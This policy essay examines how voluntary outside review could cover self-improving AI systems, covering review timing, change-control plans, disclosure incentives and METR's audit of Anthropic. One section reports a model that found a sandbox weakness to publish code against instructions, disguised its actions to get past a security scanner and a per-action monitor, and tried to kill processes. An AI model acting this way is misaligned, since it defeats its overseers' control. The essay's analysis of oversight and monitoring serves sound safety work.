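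AI reviewers could instead list outcomes, as research policies do, and ask whether a developer can reasonably anticipate any of them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) finds this standard in the rules for biology. For a self-improving system, the outcomes might include disabling a monitor, acquiring computing power without permission, or evading shutdown, and tests already exist for some of these.

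Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest testing for dangerous abilities through harmless substitutes. To learn whether a robotic laboratory could make a dangerous pathogen on its own, evaluators could ask it to make a benign one and count the steps it completes without help. They would decide beforehand how many steps are too many. Someone reviewing a self-improving AI system could similarly let it improve a small model in a sealed environment, after deciding how much progress would be too much.

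This is only a partial fix. Biologists can often guess what a genetic change will do because they have studied pathogens for so long, while AI researchers have little experience of dangerous self-modification. AI researchers could at least start a shared catalogue of faults they have already seen, such as deleted log markers. It would work like a DNA database and, like one, would detect only what someone has seen before.

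### Public money does not pay for the work

*Anticipating Biological Risk*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that using federal grants to control biology research leaves gaps in both the rules for privately funded work and the government's knowledge of it. Private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so the same approach would leave those gaps across nearly the whole industry.

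The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) has proposed that Congress extend oversight of dual-use research to private companies and to work done on computers. The proposal concerns AI in biology, but a similar law could cover self-improving AI. Such a rule can work without being tied to grants, as pathogen registration does for companies and universities alike.

Redesigning the scheme can't fully remove this difference while review stays voluntary. The government could make review a condition of something laboratories want, such as a public contract, as it has made screening a condition of selling DNA to federally funded researchers. But a laboratory that could do without the contract could still refuse review.

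### The argument that voluntary assessment is not enough

Bloomfield and colleagues considered a similar case, AI models trained on large amounts of biological data. A group of developers had promised to evaluate such models before release and to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. Bloomfield and colleagues welcome the promise but argue that voluntary assessment "will not be sufficient", because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model developers lack expertise in biosecurity, and there is no standard way to evaluate the risks. Society also doesn't rely on scientists' voluntary promises to protect people in medical research or to keep live Ebola virus contained.

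The article proposes mandatory evaluation before release, but only for a narrow class of models: those trained on very large biological datasets with, for example, more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and those trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data. A federal agency could impose safety measures regardless of who funded the model, but it would start from a presumption of openness.

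The argument applies only partly to self-improving AI. Pressure to move quickly is probably stronger at frontier laboratories, which compete for revenue as well as recognition. Self-improving AI also lacks standard tests, and H.R. 10180 would not create one. But frontier laboratories have expertise in AI research and may understand their systems better than any outside reviewer. Their own assessments are therefore better informed than those of a biologist with no training in biosecurity, though at least as self-interested. The proposed remedy would also need to start earlier, before internal use.

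Harvard's Belfer Center, also writing about AI and biological threats, argues more broadly that the governance of frontier AI depends too much on voluntary restraint. It considers companies' safety policies useful but inconsistent and vulnerable to competition. These are arguments against relying on voluntary review alone, but such review could still help develop the missing tests. DNA companies similarly screened orders for years before the government set out to verify how well they did it.

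## When should a review happen if the system keeps changing?

A review just before public release comes too late to affect the research that a self-improving system has already done, but an earlier review covers a version that the laboratory may soon replace. An agreement on voluntary review therefore has to specify what triggers the first review and any later ones.

### Internal use before release

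In July 2026, OpenAI described problems with a model it had not yet released. It had built the model to work on its own for very long periods, and two months earlier had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model misbehaved while only the company's staff had access to it, in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught.

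One incident occurred during AI research, while OpenAI was testing the model on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better training method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it followed the challenge's instructions, which asked for entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then published the method. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants and Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model, had already copied the method. A review before the model's public release would have come too late to prevent this.

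In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised part of what it was doing to get past a security scanner. Each step could look acceptable to a monitor that checked one action at a time.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. However, OpenAI gives no catch rate, and it rated the severity of the misses itself. In one miss that it rated "low-severity", the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill, and the command failed only because it timed out. An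 outside reviewer might have rated that miss differently.

The case is a good argument for review before internal use, but such a review could have missed the behaviour, which appeared only when the model worked for a long time. The reviewers could at least have asked how OpenAI would notice a problem and how fast it could stop the model. The case also suggests that a serious incident should be enough to trigger another review.

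Governments have had little part in this stage. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the American and British testing institutes assessed models only before external deployment and had no way to follow systems in internal use. The American centre can now test unreleased models, but companies still choose which ones to send. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments continuously evaluate internally deployed models and interview or survey the companies' technical staff. OpenAI accepts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

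### What can change in 30 days

The June 2026 order allows the government up to 30 days with a model. If the length of task that the best models can do doubles every *D* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(30/*D*) during a 30-day review. That factor is about 1.19 with a doubling time of four months, and about 1.26 with the 89-day doubling time in METR's January 2026 table. At these rates, if the best model could do 12-hour tasks when the review began, the best model at the end could do tasks of about 14 or 15 hours.

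That modest change wouldn't make the verdict worthless. The wait before the review matters more. If a laboratory used a model internally for six months before submitting it, the frontier would have moved by a factor of about 2.8 at the slower pace and 4.1 at the faster one. These figures describe a trend across many models, but actual progress comes in jumps when a laboratory finishes a new one.

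A self-modifying agent can change much more often. If it accepts one change a day, it will go through 30 new versions during a 30-day review of the original. Some agents may change even faster. The Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds in about two weeks. At that pace, it would complete about 170 rounds in 30 days, though not every round produces an agent worth keeping.

The changes can also add up to a large difference in ability. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent rewrite the software around a fixed model, using comparisons between its attempts and those of other agents in its archive. Its score on the Polyglot programming benchmark rose from 50.8% to 93.3%, and the finished software scored 96.9% when they moved it to a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A laboratory could therefore give a new model all the accumulated improvements at once, and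 a reviewer who had tested that model with ordinary software would have greatly underestimated its ability.

A safety verdict may stop being valid as the system changes. Gong, Bi and colleagues point out in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) that updates which are safe one at a time may not be safe in combination. For example, one update might let an agent save passwords in its notes, and a later one might let it share its notes with other agents. Each update could pass a test that the two together would fail.

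Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose an agent always obeys a certain safety rule at first, and each change makes it 1% less likely to do so. A test that compares each version only with the previous one could easily miss such a small drop, but after 30 changes the agent would obey the rule only 74% of the time. To catch this, Gong and colleagues recommend testing each update and also tracking the agent over many updates. They also want developers to record which later systems reused a change, because removing a bad behavior from one agent doesn't remove it from models trained on that agent's work.

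### Choosing a trigger

Reviewers and laboratories could agree on any of several triggers for a review.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Dangers to customers from a finished model | Everything the model did inside the company | Low, because laboratories already test at this point |
| First internal use | Dangers that existing tests can find, before the model starts work | Behaviour that appears only in long use, and later changes | Delays the laboratory's own research with each new model |
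| A set rise in measured ability | Fast progress, whenever it happens | Changes in behaviour that don't affect the score | Constant testing, and arguments over scores |
| A change in what the system may modify | New power over tests, monitors or training code, before the system uses it | Improvement within the old limits, and access taken without permission | Low, if such changes are rare |
| A fixed calendar | Slow drift, and changes that nobody reported | Anything that happens and does its harm between dates | Steady, even when little has changed |

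Reviews triggered by gains in ability keep pace with progress. If a review were due whenever the time horizon rose by half, reviews would come about every 71 days with a four-month doubling time and every 52 days with an 89-day one. If reviews came every 90 days instead, the horizon would grow by two-thirds between reviews at the slower pace and double at the faster one.

But the trigger depends on accurate measurement, and METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating. Broader definitions of ability are even harder to apply. Under one threshold from Clymer and colleagues, AI automates most of a laboratory's research once giving up its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. No laboratory is going to test that directly. The threshold conveys the scale of the change well, but they did not intend it as a trigger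 for action.

A change in what the system may modify is easier to observe, because somebody at the laboratory normally has to grant the permission. Reviewing these changes also focuses effort where mistakes spread furthest. An agent that weakens its own tests may accept many bad changes afterwards, whereas a bad new tool affects only the job it is used for. Gong and colleagues therefore want the strictest checks on changes to evaluators and update procedures, with approval from an authority that the update can't alter. This trigger would have missed OpenAI's GitHub incident, though, since nobody had given the model permission to publish there.

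The best combination is probably a review before first internal use, another whenever the system gains power over its tests, monitors or training, and another after any serious incident. A quarterly review could catch what those triggers miss. Public release would then need only a shorter check on risks to customers, because the reviewers would already know the system.

### Approving a process instead of a version

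Even with well-chosen triggers, reviewers would struggle to keep up with a system that changes every day. They could instead agree with the laboratory in advance on which changes the system may make and which tests each change must pass. Only changes that depart from the agreement would then need review.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has waived the new filing for changes that fit a "predetermined change control plan", which the FDA reviews along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan contain three parts:

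- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with the pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA's 2025 edition of the guidance keeps these parts. Plans can cover updates that software makes automatically as well as those made by people. If a change is in the plan and the manufacturer follows the protocol, the manufacturer records the change and releases it. Otherwise, a significant change will probably need a new filing. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the FDA can ask a court to have the device seized or to issue an injunction.

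The law also requires the original device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get a weak product approved by promising to fix it. When a company seeks clearance for a later device because it resembles this one, the FDA compares the new device with the version originally authorised, not versions changed under the plan. This makes it harder for a series of small losses in safety or effectiveness to lower the standard.

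Fibresolve, a program that reads chest scans for signs of a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has such a plan. Its second version added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity to the analysis. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study whose team included staff of the manufacturer, compared this version with the authorised one on the same 300 patients. The new version detected the disease in 44.6% of the patients who had it, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled it out in 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%. These gains could be due to chance, but the protocol did not require an improvement. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original device. It also had to score no more than 10 percentage points below the old version on either measure, which it did.

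That was one planned change, tested once. A self-modifying agent would take such a test repeatedly, which makes a lucky pass more likely. The comparison with the old version had a 5% chance of passing a new version that was just bad enough that it should fail. If an agent produced 30 such versions, each tested independently, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A plan for an AI agent would therefore need stricter pass marks, fresh test questions and a limit on the number of attempts.

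Such a plan might allow a coding agent to change its prompts and tools, but not its tests or access permissions. An automatic gate, like the one in Ganesan's Infinity Machine, would test each change on hidden tasks and compare the results with those of the version people had reviewed. Reviewers would examine any other kind of change. They would also review the agent again after a fixed number of accepted changes, to check the combined effect.

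An FDA plan is less suited to automated AI research. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that such a plan is not "blanket permission" for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A laboratory that automates its research intends to do all three. Fibresolve also performs a single task, and doctors could check nearly all of its answers against tissue samples, but there is no comparable set of correct answers for a general research system. A plan could still set rules for how the research proceeds, such as which training runs an AI system may start and what a person must check before the next model goes into use.

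Even in medicine, experience with change control plans is limited. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* finds that only a minority of the devices authorised in 2024 documented one, partly because the FDA didn't finalise its guidance until that December.

### Whether people can read enough to review it

Reviewers may be unable to read all that the systems produce, whenever the review happens. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) describes a hypothetical laboratory with 10,000 automated researchers. Each writes about 1,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per second, for a total of about a trillion a day. A staff of 1,000 people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would average about 100 million words a day. The machines therefore write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people can read. If the number of agents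 grows with the world's computing power, that ratio will reach about a million in four years.

The number of agents is realistic, since Anthropic had about 30,000 working at any one time in August. Even if the agents wrote only a hundredth as much as in Lermen's estimate, the 1,000 readers could still cover only about 1% of the text.

Reviewers can't read everything the system produces, but they don't need to, because much of it consists of failed attempts and intermediate reasoning that never affect the next version. A person can read 30 accepted code changes in a month if the laboratory has kept them separate from the rest of the output. A whole laboratory makes far more changes, so its reviewers would need AI to do most of the sorting. Lermen describes a Google DeepMind proposal in which monitors that are cheap to run pass uncertain cases to more capable ones. Anthropic and OpenAI already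 use automatic monitors on their own agents.

Lermen doubts that this will be enough. People tend to stop checking a process that usually works. Many monitors rely on a model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, and an automated researcher looking for efficiency might design successors that reason in a form nobody can read. Researchers also don't yet know how to guarantee that the monitor itself is trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues would let developers rely on AI to assess safety evidence only if they have a compelling reason to trust it. Choosing a monitor from a different company wouldn't fully solve the problem, because two models can share blind spots.

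It is therefore safer to use AI to choose what people read than to replace their judgement, and people should also read a random sample of the records it passes. If they read 300 randomly chosen records and find no serious fault, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records contain one that they would have recognised. But 1% of a million records is 10,000, so a sample of 300 could easily miss a single act of sabotage. Reviewers would need to rely on the monitor to have a good chance of finding it, after testing the monitor on planted sabotage as Chan and colleagues suggest.

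## Why would a lab submit its system, and why might it not?

Laboratories have commercial reasons to accept a review of a product they are about to sell. Those reasons are weaker for an internal system that does AI research, because customers never see it. Laboratories also have a reason to refuse, because reviewers need the records that rivals would most like to read.

### What a laboratory gains

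Customers and investors can't easily judge an AI system themselves, so a favorable outside review is worth money. In 2026 Virginia told a state commission to study a scheme based on this idea, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. Developers would volunteer their systems for review by expert bodies, and systems that met safety benchmarks would earn a seal of approval. Such a seal is more useful for a chatbot than for a research system. Few customers will ask how much of a model was designed by an earlier model, though investors might, since an agent that reports false improvements wastes their money.

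A review can also find faults while they are still easy to fix. This matters more for self-improving systems than for ordinary products, because a fault in one model can spread to later models it helps build. But a lab can get much of this benefit from its own testers without telling anyone, so outside reviewers add to it only by finding faults the lab's staff would have missed.

There is little evidence so far that cooperating with governments makes a law unnecessary, although companies often hope it will. Anthropic (2026) credits voluntary safety policies, including its own, with helping to inform early AI rules, and points to new requirements in California, New York and the European Union. A company that wants good rules will count that as a success, but a company opposed to any rules may decline voluntary review to avoid setting a precedent.

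Regular contact with government testers might also protect a lab from sudden intervention. When Anthropic released its Fable model to the public, officials feared that users could get around the safeguards. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them. If an established review had been in place, officials might have raised their concern before the release. But a cautious lawyer could conclude that a company shouldn't give officials evidence that might alarm them.

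### What it risks

The costs are easier to foresee:

- A 30-day review takes up a quarter to a third of the three or four months between noticeably better models. If the laboratory can't use the new model in the meantime, its own research slows down too.
- Research methods may leak. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets the company cut details of its training methods from public reports, and forbids outside reviewers to disclose a model's architecture, cost or size. Someone reviewing automated research would need to see much of this material.
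- Findings may end up in court. If a reviewer reports a fault, the laboratory releases the model anyway and the fault hurts someone, the victim's lawyers can use the report to show that the company knew.
- A rival may decline the review and use the time to get ahead.

### Why silence might count as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that firms will disclose voluntarily even when they have something to hide. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it at no cost, while buyers know only that quality varies. The seller with the best goods will prove their quality. Buyers then conclude that a silent seller is not the best, which gives the second-best seller a reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument.

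For example, suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. If no seller discloses, buyers pay the average, 0.5, so every seller above 0.5 does better by disclosing. Once those sellers disclose, the average among the rest falls to 0.25. Sellers above 0.25 then disclose too, and the process continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing.

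A disclosure cost stops the process partway. If the cost is 0.2, a seller discloses only when its quality exceeds the silent group's average by more than 0.2.

| Round | Silent group's average, free disclosure | Who then discloses | Silent group's average, cost of 0.2 | Who then discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Above 0.50 | 0.50 | Above 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Above 0.25 | 0.35 | Above 0.55 |
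| 3 | 0.125 | Above 0.125 | 0.275 | Above 0.475 |
| End | 0 | Everyone but the worst | 0.20 | Above 0.40 |

If every seller below some quality *t* stays silent, their average quality is *t*/2. A seller exactly at *t* gets *t* − *c* by disclosing, where *c* is the cost of disclosure, and *t*/2 by staying silent. These are equal when *t* = 2*c*, so sellers with quality below 2*c* stay silent. At a cost of 0.2, that is the lowest 40%, and at a cost of 0.5 or more nobody discloses.

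For an AI laboratory, *c* covers the delay, possible leaks and legal risk of a review. Nobody has measured it. In this model, the sellers who stay silent are always the worst ones, so voluntary review would tend to miss the laboratories that most need it. In practice, *c* differs between laboratories. A laboratory with unusually good research methods has more to lose from a leak, so some good laboratories may stay silent too, and outsiders then learn less from any laboratory's silence.

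### Systems that outsiders don't know about

The argument also holds only if outsiders know there is something to disclose. They usually know when a company sells a model, but not what the company runs internally. In support of H.R. 10180, the office of Rep. George Whitesides notes that the most advanced systems at the largest laboratories are not always the ones the public sees.

In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, some firms have nothing to report, and outsiders can't tell them apart from firms that are hiding something. Suppose that only half of all laboratories have a test result, that disclosing it is free, and that a laboratory without a result is of average quality. The laboratories without results raise the average quality of the silent group, which makes silence more attractive to the others. A laboratory with a result then discloses it only if its quality is above √2 − 1, or about 0.41.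 About 41% of the laboratories with results therefore stay silent, roughly the same share as when every laboratory has a result and disclosure costs 0.2.

A laboratory may also be unsure whether its news will be welcome. Silence can be safest for a firm that doesn't know what its audience wants, according to an article on CLS Blue Sky Blog. If AI systems do most of a laboratory's research, for example, the news may please an investor but alarm a regulator. Anthropic still published its figure of 26%, so this uncertainty doesn't keep every laboratory quiet.

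Informed outsiders may already treat a company's silence as a bad sign. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies in July, using public documents and a survey. Four companies did not answer the survey, and three of them received the only failing grades overall, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). On information sharing, three companies received a B− or better and the other six received a D+ or worse. Poor safety practices could explain part of this pattern. Mistral, one of the three that failed, replied that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. A bad grade does a company little harm unless its customers act on it.

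### Could H.R. 10180 discourage laboratories?

In the economists' model, the disclosures that H.R. 10180 would attach to new testing agreements raise *c*, the cost of taking part. If *c* rose from 0.2 to 0.3, the share of laboratories staying out would rise from 40% to 60%. The real effect is unknown, but the disclosures would likely reduce participation, because the bill offers laboratories nothing in exchange. The House text also has no confidentiality clause, so a laboratory would have to rely on the agreement itself or on general trade secret law to protect its figures.

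The government could lose more than it gains by asking for the new disclosure. If a laboratory refused, NIST would lose the tests for hacking and biological risks as well as the information about research. Congress could let those tests go ahead anyway, but then the laboratory would lose nothing by refusing.

The bill could also lead laboratories to measure less. NIST could ask for metrics that a laboratory already keeps, so a laboratory that expected awkward questions could stop keeping them. Any estimate it then prepared for NIST would be less informative than a figure it used to run its own research.

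Supporters of the bill can reply that nearly every major American laboratory already takes part. Meta was the main one without an agreement announced by NIST as of May 2026. Outsiders would therefore notice if a company left and wonder why. Withdrawal would also annoy a government that has shown, in the case of Fable, that it can act against a model within hours. And because the bill leaves existing agreements alone, only newcomers and companies that renegotiate would find participation more burdensome at first.

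This makes a mass withdrawal unlikely, but a laboratory can keep its agreement and submit less. The bill's duty to disclose applies only "in carrying out such evaluation", so a company that sent NIST fewer models, or sent them later, would have less to disclose without breaking any promise. Outsiders would find this hard to see, because the list of signatories would stay the same.

### How well companies have kept earlier promises

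In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included having outsiders test their models and protecting unreleased weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence on each company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

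These scores probably understate what the companies did. A company scored zero on a question if it had published no evidence, but most of the commitments didn't require it to publish any, and a company may have good security reasons for saying little about how it protects its weights. Some signatories hardly develop models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. The companies most likely to build self-improving systems therefore did better than the average suggests. But Wang and colleagues point out that the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so the public can't tell how much the companies did because of them.

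The companies had pledged to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that few had kept this pledge, and that leading companies' terms of service still prohibited independent safety research. Several companies had indicated that they would not change until the government compelled them.

The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also all weakened or dropped more demanding pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Those views could affect the institute's grades, but Anthropic's change, at least, is clear from its own documents.

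### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new policy explains the change as a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

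Anthropic also found its own thresholds hard to use, because its tests often gave no clear answer on whether a model had crossed one. It had hoped that a crossing would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results persuaded few people, and American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it expected to need later were more than any single company could put in place. One was security against the most capable states, which a RAND report it cites describes as "currently not possible".

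A lab may also decline to submit a model if a bad verdict would automatically stop development, since it can avoid the verdict by not submitting. Anthropic's old policy created a similar incentive. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it.

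The old pledge was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that the company would pause, disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some people now consider laboratories' safety commitments worthless. The new policy may well describe Anthropic's intentions more accurately, but the company will find it harder to convince people that its next promise is binding.

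Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over every competitor. A later revision adds that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic has also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An outside review is mandatory only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, and Anthropic judges whether the report meets both conditions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has also been able to request a review.

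Anthropic dropped the promise that could have made it fall behind its competitors, and added promises that mainly take staff time. Other labs would probably do the same. A pledge to accept reviews is therefore more likely to last if the reviewer can't halt development, but such a review also protects the public less.

### What could make laboratories more willing

A safe harbour would address the fear of lawsuits. SecureBio proposes protecting developers from liability if they submit their models to testing and address the risks that testers find. But complete immunity would shield a company that passed an easy test and then caused harm, and would remove a financial reason to be careful. A narrower rule could keep the reviewer's findings out of court while leaving the company liable for any harm. American law already gives similar protection to reports of medical errors that hospitals send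 to patient-safety organisations.

Congress would also have to define what counts as addressing a risk. With a self-improving system, a laboratory could fix the version that reviewers saw while its successors kept the fault. The protection should lapse if the laboratory doesn't check later versions for the fault. Klyman and colleagues propose a different safe harbour, which would stop companies from banning or suing independent researchers for good-faith testing. It would help outsiders examine public models but would not give them access to internal ones.

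The government could also use its power as a customer to encourage review, much as it has used research funding to promote DNA screening. SecureBio recommends independent evaluation of biological risks for every model the government buys or deploys, and a similar rule could cover self-improvement. But that rule would apply only to the model being sold. To cover the internal research system, the government would have to require a review of the seller's other models too, which would give a company more reason to turn down the contract.

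A clear standard could make a review less burdensome, even without legal protection or a contract. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, interviewed DNA companies and their customers, nearly all of whom said that the biggest burden of screening was not knowing what counted as good enough. The companies also worried that they were spending more on screening than their competitors. Hovde and colleagues conclude that screening should be compulsory, but a published standard would remove some of the same uncertainty for AI laboratories under a voluntary scheme.

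Joint commitments, such as a 30-day review that every leading lab accepts, would address the problem of rivals that don't submit. Anthropic has promised to match competitors' protections in some cases, if it has strong evidence of what those protections are. Reviews by a common examiner could provide that evidence.

Such agreements may conflict with competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If laboratories agree to use the same tests and each decides alone what to do about the results, the agreement resembles an ordinary industry standard and should be fairly easy to defend. If they agree to hold back new models until everyone has passed, it looks more like a cartel that restricts supply. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society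 that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings.

A shared 30-day wait falls between these two cases. Laboratories could reduce the legal risk by each signing a separate contract with an independent reviewer, who would not share one laboratory's research methods with another. They could also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge the plan, or ask Congress for an exemption. The six signatories of the Accord had encouragement from the White House, but that does not by itself exempt an agreement from the Sherman Act.

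## Can a reviewer check what a lab reports?

A reviewer can check much of what a laboratory reports, but only by reading its private records, so the public has to trust the reviewer. The fullest example so far is METR's work at Anthropic, which led to two reports on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence before METR published.

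### What METR saw

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working on the project between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

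METR's list of what it could read, which thezvi quotes, includes:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and answers;
- past data on how efficient the company's training methods were;
- the computing power that went into training, area by area;
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances;
- staff surveys, counts of code and spending on AI agents;
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

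METR also held about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration met METR's staff often, collected data and did some of the analysis. Anthropic turned down a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

METR didn't test Anthropic's unreleased models, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it neither requested nor received access to them. A government tester normally does the opposite, testing the model without seeing the company's research records. METR's approach suits automated AI research better, since a test of a model can't show how much work the model has done for the company. But METR had to take Anthropic's word for how well the unreleased models performed.

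### How METR reached its estimate

METR's main measure was AECI, an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI. METR could place a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public models by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access. METR then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Calculation | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
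|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval makes the main result look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Brinsa reports that changing the assumed difficulty produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

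The figure of 1.4 also fits poorly with the main result. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. The public can't tell which is right. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it could not publish, and its team did not fully agree. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR still believed the rate had doubled.

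METR then had to work out the cause. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training computing power faster than before. One researcher recalled that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

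METR's guess of about 80% for AI's share applies to October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. The guess deserves more weight than an outsider's because it comes from people who had seen the evidence, but it is not a measurement.

The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which benchmarks can score. METR was told that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

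### The public report and the private one

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns a document Anthropic published in August. Anthropic also gave METR the private version, so METR could compare it with the public one.

The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR found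 that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the company's doubt about whether it had crossed the threshold in its own safety policy, which is set at a factor of two. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Someone with only the public version could not have discovered this. Comparing two versions of a report is also much quicker than an 11-week investigation, so other laboratories could easily offer it.

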